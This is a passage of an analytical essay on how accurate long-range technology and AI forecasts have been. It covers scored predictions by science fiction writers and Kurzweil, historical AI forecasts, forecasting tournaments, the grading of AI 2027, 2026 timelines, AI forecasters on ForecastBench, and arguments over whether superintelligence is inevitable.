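Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, believes that AI could make this the most important century in human history. Critics told him that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky recounts in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they were famous for their stories rather than for successful predictions.

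Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and ignored the fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated each one's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on) by guessing how far it departed from conventional wisdom at the time. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

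| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and passages from books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. One of Heinlein's predictions about the common cold had to be right, because he wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that they would have conquered it.

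The difficulty ratings are the most useful part of the study and the least certain. Knowing how things turned out can make a successful prediction look more obvious than it was. Someone at Arb lowered the rating from 4 to 3 for Clarke's prediction about people running a business from Tahiti by satellite, and Karnofsky disagreed. With only 24 difficult predictions from Clarke, a few such changes would noticeably alter his percentage. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones.

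Other scorers might also disagree about what came true. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten matched predictions on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the model's harsher scores closer to Arb's.

### Kurzweil's scores

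Scorers disagree most about Kurzweil, who has made many bold predictions with dates. He says 86% of them were correct. The programmer Dan Luu traced this figure to a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were right and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Counting those 12 as wrong would lower the score to 78%.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *How We're Predicting AI*, organised two outside assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Most of the raters came from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and they marked each prediction as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Luu graded a different set, a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence of his accuracy.

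| Scorer | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% correct |
| Armstrong's raters | 172 about 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's raters | 105 about 2019 | 12% true, 52% false |
| Luu | 59 from the Wikipedia list | 7% correct (4 of 59) |

Some of the variation is real, since predictions 20 years ahead are harder than predictions 10 years ahead. The lists of predictions also differ, and Wikipedia's left out Kurzweil's correct 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000.

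Much of the rest depends on how the scorer treats predictions that come true late. Kurzweil predicted that in the early 2000s phones would translate conversations between people speaking different languages. Luu marked this wrong because the technology was still poor many years later. Phones can now do it fairly well, so a generous scorer might say that Kurzweil was right but early. That is reasonable for judging whether something is possible, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide by a certain date, and Kurzweil's forecasts are valued largely for their dates.

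Luu disputes even the 12%, because it is the share of ratings that were "true", not the share of predictions, and raters could skip any predictions they liked. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If two raters call a prediction true and a third can't decide, the average rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the share of false predictions from 52% to 30%. By either method, far more of the predictions for 2019 were false than true.

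Luu also found that the correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as the wide use of cochlear implants by 2019. The bold ones, which depended on Kurzweil's theory of accelerating progress, mostly failed. In 2001, for example, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he had moved his predicted date to 2029.

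### "Fine" or "poor"?

Karnofsky judged the record of the three science fiction writers "fine" and Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu examined people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged all of their records poor. Of those whose predictions were clear enough to score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

Karnofsky and Luu were studying different people, and Luu accepts that the science fiction writers would beat his futurists even under stricter scoring. They also disagree about what counts as a success. Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous predictions and near misses, whereas Luu leaves out only the ambiguous ones and counts near misses as misses. Arb put both in one category, so nobody can apply Luu's rule exactly. If every prediction in that category counts as a miss, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%,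 Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%, all still far above 7%.

Luu would also throw out some of the statements that Arb counted as successes, because they don't predict anything definite. One was that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity, which would have been true whatever happened. Another was that pollution would become more apparent and that people would try harder to deal with it. Nobody has rescored the whole set without such statements, so their effect on the percentages is unknown.

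They disagree more deeply about what a track record is for. Karnofsky distinguishes making interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true from knowing how likely they are to come true. He thinks past futurists could often do the first but not the second. The first is enough for his purpose, because a 50% chance, or even a much lower one, that this is the most important century would justify attention. He also expects today's forecasters to do better than the science fiction writers, who mostly seem to have been guessing casually.

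Luu wants to know which methods work so he can judge people who use the same methods now. The futurists he reviewed tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and they rarely studied their own mistakes. He argues that attaching probabilities to a forecast won't fix this if the most important number in it is a guess.

For comparison, Luu chose some people he remembered as accurate, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50% on predictions mostly 5 to 10 years ahead. Luu thinks deep knowledge of a subject made them more accurate. But he admits that choosing people from memory could bias the result, and Wise found no such advantage for experts.

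A forecaster's percentage of correct forecasts means little without a measure of how difficult they were. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has by his own count won all 23 of his settled bets, but he mostly bets against people who make extreme claims, so he rarely has to foresee anything unusual.

Pessimists don't appear to do better than optimists. Luu studied the pessimists less thoroughly but found the same habits. When the famines that Paul Ehrlich had predicted for the 1970s didn't come, he changed the opening of *The Population Bomb* to say "1970s and 1980s".

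The evidence supports Karnofsky's conclusion that thoughtful people can make surprising predictions decades ahead and get a fair share of them right. Asimov's 1964 prediction of phones with screens, for example, was not an obvious guess. Luu is also right that this gives no reason to trust a particular futurist's confidence or dates, and that well-known futurists have often been unreliable on both. Karnofsky's conclusion can help a reader decide whether to take a possibility seriously, but Luu's is more relevant to judging a specific schedule.

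### Why the record teaches less than researchers hoped

Muehlhauser searched for good studies of long-range forecasting in his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy and came away disappointed. He gave seven reasons. Three are the vague wording, missing or conflicting records and unstated confidence that make old forecasts hard to check. The other four are:

- Researchers usually have nothing simple to compare the forecasts with, such as an extended trend or a poll of educated people at the time, so they can't tell how difficult the forecasts were.
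- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results.
- Hardly any study can show why some forecasts did better than others, because researchers did not assign people to different methods at random.
- Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make now, in their subjects and in the training and methods behind them.

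The 25-year study, published later, addresses several of these problems with precise questions, probabilities and a simple standard for comparison. But its forecasters answered anonymously and in a hurry, and the specialists may have differed from the others in ways besides expertise.

In judging forecasts about superintelligence, the hardest problem to overcome is that past forecasts differ from present ones. The results of Tetlock's superforecasters don't solve it, because most of their questions closed within six months. They were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before, which suggests that their accuracy declines slowly, but extending that result from one year to twenty would be a guess.

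Muehlhauser's list is a reason to treat any base rate from these studies as tentative. The studies are still worth using, because someone who ignores them has to start from some other number, and will probably choose one that suits the argument they already believe.

### A fair base rate

When a thoughtful person predicts that a specific technology will arrive by a date several decades away, a fair starting estimate of the chance that they are right is about 40%. Kahn and Wiener got about 45% of their predictions right, and the American forecasters Wise studied got less than half. The three science fiction writers together got 44%, or 37% if ambiguous predictions and near misses count as wrong. On difficult predictions alone, they got 25 of 62, or 40%. These numbers are close partly by luck, since the researchers used different rules, and any starting estimate between 30% and 50% would be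 defensible.

The starting estimate should be much lower for a sweeping change that a futurist derives from one big idea, especially accelerating progress. Luu's scores for Kaku, Kurzweil and Dixon suggest 10% or less. For a major political change that is plausible but has not started, the 25-year study suggests about 12% to 23% over 25 years.

Each of these numbers is a starting point, and good evidence about a particular claim can justify a very different estimate. By 2005, for example, a forecaster who had followed North Korea's weapons programme had reason to go far above 12%.

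A forecaster's confidence should move the estimate only a little unless their record supports it. Kahn and Wiener called all hundred of their innovations very likely, and more than half failed to arrive by the forecast date. The 40% is the chance that something arrives roughly when the forecaster said it would. Some of the forecasts counted as failures, such as translating phones, came true later.

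Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, so claims about effects should start with a lower probability. In the example claim, there should be more doubt that AI systems will hold deciding power by 2045 than that AI will beat leading specialists by the end of 2035.

Wise found that predictions of a continuing status quo were neither more nor less accurate than predictions of change, so this record doesn't favour people who predict that little will change. A specific forecast of upheaval can fail because a different upheaval happens. People in 1967 who dismissed the idea of human hibernation were right, but many of them would also have dismissed the idea that most adults would one day carry a computer in their pocket.

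## The track record of forecasts about AI

The 40% starting estimate comes from forecasts about all kinds of technology. Forecasts about AI have their own record, which goes back almost seventy years. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s mostly expected too much too soon, while forecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated progress.

### The first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a speech he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints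 the predictions.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The theorem took almost as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks, and psychology never took the form that Simon and Newell expected. Simon nevertheless called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) and said he would make them again. That is a fair defence of the chess prediction if only the direction of progress matters, but Simon had given a deadline.

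People also quote Simon as saying in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of old AI forecasts, traced the line to 1960 and found that it sounds bolder out of context, because Simon added that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. His claim about what machines could do was still wrong in 1980, but his guess about which jobs would stay human was much better.

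The mathematician I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines and set off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970, eight years after that guess, he expected a machine that could far surpass any person's intellect in 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date.

Some of the most famous overconfident forecasts about AI are doubtful evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". But in 1967 Minsky had written that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

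Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nobody had built such a computer by 2022, so about three in five respondents were too optimistic. John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, said in 1977 that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. That range reflected his uncertainty, but it was too wide to help anyone plan.

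### Limits that machines passed

Sceptics made the opposite mistake. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could manage only two. He thought significant progress on the other two would require an entirely different kind of computer, of which the human brain was the only example. He believed, for instance, that a program could not cope with ambiguity in the ways people do.

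Dreyfus described the programs of his day accurately. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (Braun, 2017) recounts that one program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and that none could beat an amateur in 1965. In 1967 Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, played a newer program and lost. His criticism of early methods holds up well, since researchers had to abandon hand-written rules to make much progress with language. But today's language models handle ambiguous sentences easily, and they run on digital computers.

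Like Dreyfus, the astrophysicist Piet Hut mistook the limits of one method for the limits of computers. After Deep Blue's victory, he said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat the best people at Go, which has far more possible positions than chess. It took 19 years. Hut admitted that he had been "way off", according to Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*. He was right that Deep Blue's method of searching through huge numbers of moves would have failed at Go, but AlphaGo succeeded by first learning from millions of human moves and then practising against itself.

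In 1968, David Levy, then Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and another AI researcher £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won, and then won a second bet covering five more years. Levy never said that computers couldn't win at chess, so he was free to change his mind as the programs improved. As he recalls in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he later correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world champion. His forecasts about Go were less successful.

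### Do experts predict AI better than other people?

Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found little support for the popular joke that forecasters always expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The predictions better fit another joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all say "twenty years", at least two of the three groups must be wrong.

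The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Kurzweil and four other people therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

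Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by type of forecaster:

| Forecaster | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People who work on general AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon. The figures don't show which explanation is correct or whose forecasts were right. The collection is also narrower than it looks, because Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

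### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They gave probabilities, tried to persuade each other, and stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

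By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
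| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils. Under the log score, the superforecasters' 2.3% receives a penalty of 3.77 and the experts' 8.6% a penalty of 2.45, whereas an answer of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.69. A single underestimate of how fast language models would improve could explain all four results, so they aren't four independent failures. But the underestimate was large, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects made it.

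The same participants overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that equipment would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts' better forecasts about AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about their own subjects.

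Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

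Participants disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction, and those whose short-run forecasts were more accurate were no more likely than the others to be on either side. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whom to trust about the long run. More questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

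### Forecasts for 2025

A later group of forecasters expected faster progress and came much closer. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

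| Question | Starting level | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (1 = human experts' benchmark) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
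| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall, but the forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Both sets included overestimates and underestimates. Among the effects, forecasters underestimated revenue, which was almost double the forecast, and overestimated public concern, which barely rose.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure. If they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and applied threefold growth, the upper end of what many assumed, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. That would still have been too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. On public concern, some respondents had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people within the year.

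Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. Another question was about the danger of AI persuading people, but OpenAI dropped that category, so nobody could score those forecasts.

Those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about how much the tests measure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except perhaps on revenue.

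### Who foresaw the proofs?

Few forecasts give a date for AI proving a famous conjecture. The closest early example, Simon and Newell's theorem prediction, named no particular problem. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict insight. They argued that people are fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take, but that mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major problem. They added that a solution was probably not close because the hypothesis was so old.

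The proof came 14 years later, with the help of Claude. This is consistent with Armstrong and Sotala's view, since they claimed only that nobody could predict when it would come, but it weakens the contrast between hard work and insight. Companies improved their models largely by adding computing power and refining their training methods, and the models then produced mathematical insights that nobody could have scheduled.

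Even forecasts made a few months ahead were too cautious. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year, some about tasks she gave AI an 80% chance of managing and others about tasks she gave it a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). In mathematics, the 80% task was to solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and several AI systems achieved perfect scores in July. The 20% task was to write a paper good enough for a top journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, though Cotra doubted that they could explain the work well enough to write the papers themselves.

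Cotra's forecasts about ordinary life held up better. She had given AI an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, and in August she couldn't tell whether any system had done it. She had given it a 20% chance of organising a wedding with a hundred guests, which AI was still far from managing. The contrast fits the gap Kapoor and colleagues describe between easily checked and open-ended tasks. Cotra admits she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Forecasters who have watched AI settle old conjectures should therefore be careful about assuming equal progress in jobs that involve other people.

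### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which a fictional American company automates programming, its AI systems speed up AI research, and they reach superintelligence during 2027. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The story's timing followed Kokotajlo's median estimate when the group began writing. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but that specific hypotheses were valuable even when each was improbable.

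The group has graded its own story twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) gives each measurable quantity a pace, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's market value was $300 billion when the story appeared. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, or roughly a third of the pace. By the same measure, computer chess advanced at a quarter of the pace Simon predicted.

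The group then averaged the results within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and combined the categories. Depending on the method, this gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which the group summarised as about 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected that method because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what the models can do. The reason is sensible, but the choice of method changes the estimate by at least as much as several months of real progress might.

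The individual results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the story had 85%.
- The leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the story gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months.
- AI sped up research less than predicted. A grader explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this low score came mostly from a change in the group's estimate of how much AI had already been helping in early 2025.

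In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% and used 75% for its calculations. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also stopped counting older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, which excluded the disappointing SWE-bench result. The rise from 65% to 75% is therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

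By August, the story's largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which hardly changed on the survey AI Futures Project had chosen to measure it. The group now wonders whether that was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. In the story, China also merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

Dividing the time the story allowed for an event by the observed pace gives a new date. An event that the story placed 20 months after publication would take about 27 months at 75% of the story's pace and 33 months at 60%. On this reasoning, the group expected AI to automate programming in mid-2027 or early 2028. The calculation assumes that events will follow the same path at a different speed. It can't show whether automated programming would lead to superintelligence within a year, or whether the resulting AI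 would turn against people, because those parts of the story, which readers found most alarming, are set in the future.

Some of the apparent successes were easy. The description of how companies train language models was already true when the story appeared, as the group acknowledges. No one has graded a rival story in the same way. A forecaster who expected slower change might also have foreseen higher revenue and unreliable personal assistants, in which case the story's success on those points would not favour its forecast for 2027 over the slower one.

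FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the timeline estimates for *AI 2027*, found some striking parallels between the story and later events. In the story, a model trained to write software turns out to be a good hacker, and a company keeps its most capable model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) concedes that it is hard to measure how many details of a story came true, and readers notice the parallels more easily than the details that never happened.

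### Current timelines

The table gives some forecasts from 2026. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | About mid-2030 (median) |
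| FutureSearch | April 2026 | AI that programs better than the best engineers | 2031 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize | November 2026 | Full automation of work | 2040 (median) |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the milestones being forecast. An AI could program better than anyone and still be unable to run a hospital ward, so Kokotajlo's 2028 and Erdil's 2040 are closer than they look. But the two still disagree, since Erdil gives only about a 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enough before 2029 to produce AI better than any human expert.

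Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median for automating programming slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 both moved their estimates about a year and a half earlier, because the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing faster and because new coding agents impressed them. FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2031. Patel had thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than Good's steady postponements, since a forecaster who always revises in the same direction should have anticipated the change. But they also show how much a few months of news can change even careful estimates.

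A simple model that Kokotajlo used in August shows where the uncertainty lies. He estimated that AI's uplift, the factor by which it speeds up programmers' work, was 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

Nobody knows today's uplift very accurately. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the other assumptions unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, while 1.2 gives May 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030. Two people who agree about the future trend could therefore make forecasts two and a half years apart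 because they disagree about today's uplift.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because two other methods gave similar dates, one based on the length of tasks AI can complete and one on company revenue. The agreement is some evidence, but the three methods are not independent. The same people chose the assumptions for each, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple model before he set his own figures for uplift.

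Since August, the AI Futures Project has also stated its forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as technically possible. If governments slow AI down, the resulting delay will not count against these forecasts. The condition makes the forecasts clearer, but anyone who quotes them as predictions of what will happen has to add an estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

### AI systems as forecasters

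AI systems now make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected them to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Cowen's estimate seems to have been much closer.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute extended the trend and expected language models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models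 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The newest models have therefore never been compared with superforecasters on the same new questions. The institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human results get older. The criticism is fair, and a new contest would resolve it.

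The website Metaculus gave a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best AI systems the same questions in four successive quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The human team won each time, although one win could have been due to chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises the Metaculus research, reports that the best human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. If the trend continued, AI systems would catch up around June 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), which took into account the software that developers build around a model to help it search for news and combine forecasts, predicted in July that AI would draw level in about six months.

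Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasters see the current market price for these questions, so they can get a respectable score by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it after accounting for the number tested. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest to doing so, so the market price is hard for people to beat too.

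All these results are for short-term forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions that have closed are mostly those with the shortest horizons. As with the superforecasters, a good record over a few months is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2045 will be.

It is hard to measure an AI's long-range accuracy by testing it on past events, because a model trained on recent text has already learned the outcomes. Telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. Search engines can also reveal the outcomes by returning pages written after the event. Researchers could avoid both problems by training a model only on text from before, for example, 2005 and asking it about 2025. Such a model would have much less to learn from than today's models, so this test would give only a rough idea of how well today's models can forecast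 twenty years ahead.

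## Testing the word "inevitable"

People who call superintelligence inevitable can mean very different things:

- It will come whatever anyone does.
- It will probably come if companies and governments keep their present incentives.
- Nobody will be able to stop it once it has begun.

If a comet had been heading for Earth in 1700, the impact would have been inevitable in the strict sense, because nobody could have deflected the comet. Traffic jams are likely given drivers' incentives, but a city can change those incentives by charging for road use. Skiers can't stop an avalanche once it starts, but they can avoid setting one off.

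Arguments about AI often start with one meaning of "inevitable" and end with another. For example, evidence that companies are racing to build superintelligence supports the claim that it is likely under present incentives. It doesn't show that a law would be useless, because a law could change those incentives.

### The case for inevitability

*Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), traces the modern version of the idea to Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge wrote that people could be surer of the singularity than of the technical processes that would bring it about. Ten years later he named three mechanisms: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion set off by machines that improve themselves, and competition among people to have such machines first.

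Competition matters most here because it explains why people might build a machine that many of them fear. A company that stops may lose customers and staff to a rival that carries on. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states face similar pressure. Leaders are more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology when they fear that other countries could attack or coerce them.

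The more groups that could build a superintelligence, the less likely it is that all of them will refrain. Suppose each group independently has a 95% chance of deciding not to build one. With five groups, the chance that they all refrain is 77%. With 20 groups it is 36%, and with 100 it is below 1%. Falling costs increase the number of groups that could build one. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in ten years, which thousands of organisations could afford.

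This calculation assumes that the groups decide independently, but a treaty, a chip shortage or a frightening accident would affect them all at once. If the United States and China had a 60% chance of making and enforcing an agreement that stopped every group, it would hardly matter whether there were 20 groups or 100. The argument is therefore a serious reason to think that, given present incentives, somebody will probably build a superintelligence if it is possible and nobody organises to prevent it.

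### Does technology drive history?

Many such arguments rest on technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more. The historian Alex Roland rejects both. In his view, technology creates options and people decide whether to take them, so they make choices both when they invent something and when they use it.

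Japan's history with guns partly supports each side. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the late 16th century. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, compares Japan with Europe and concludes that armies changed mainly because governments grew stronger, not because guns arrived. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended Japan's civil wars, they restricted gunmaking and production dwindled, although lords and farmers kept many guns. But American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1868 Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles. Japan could neglect guns for two centuries only while it faced no serious foreign threat.

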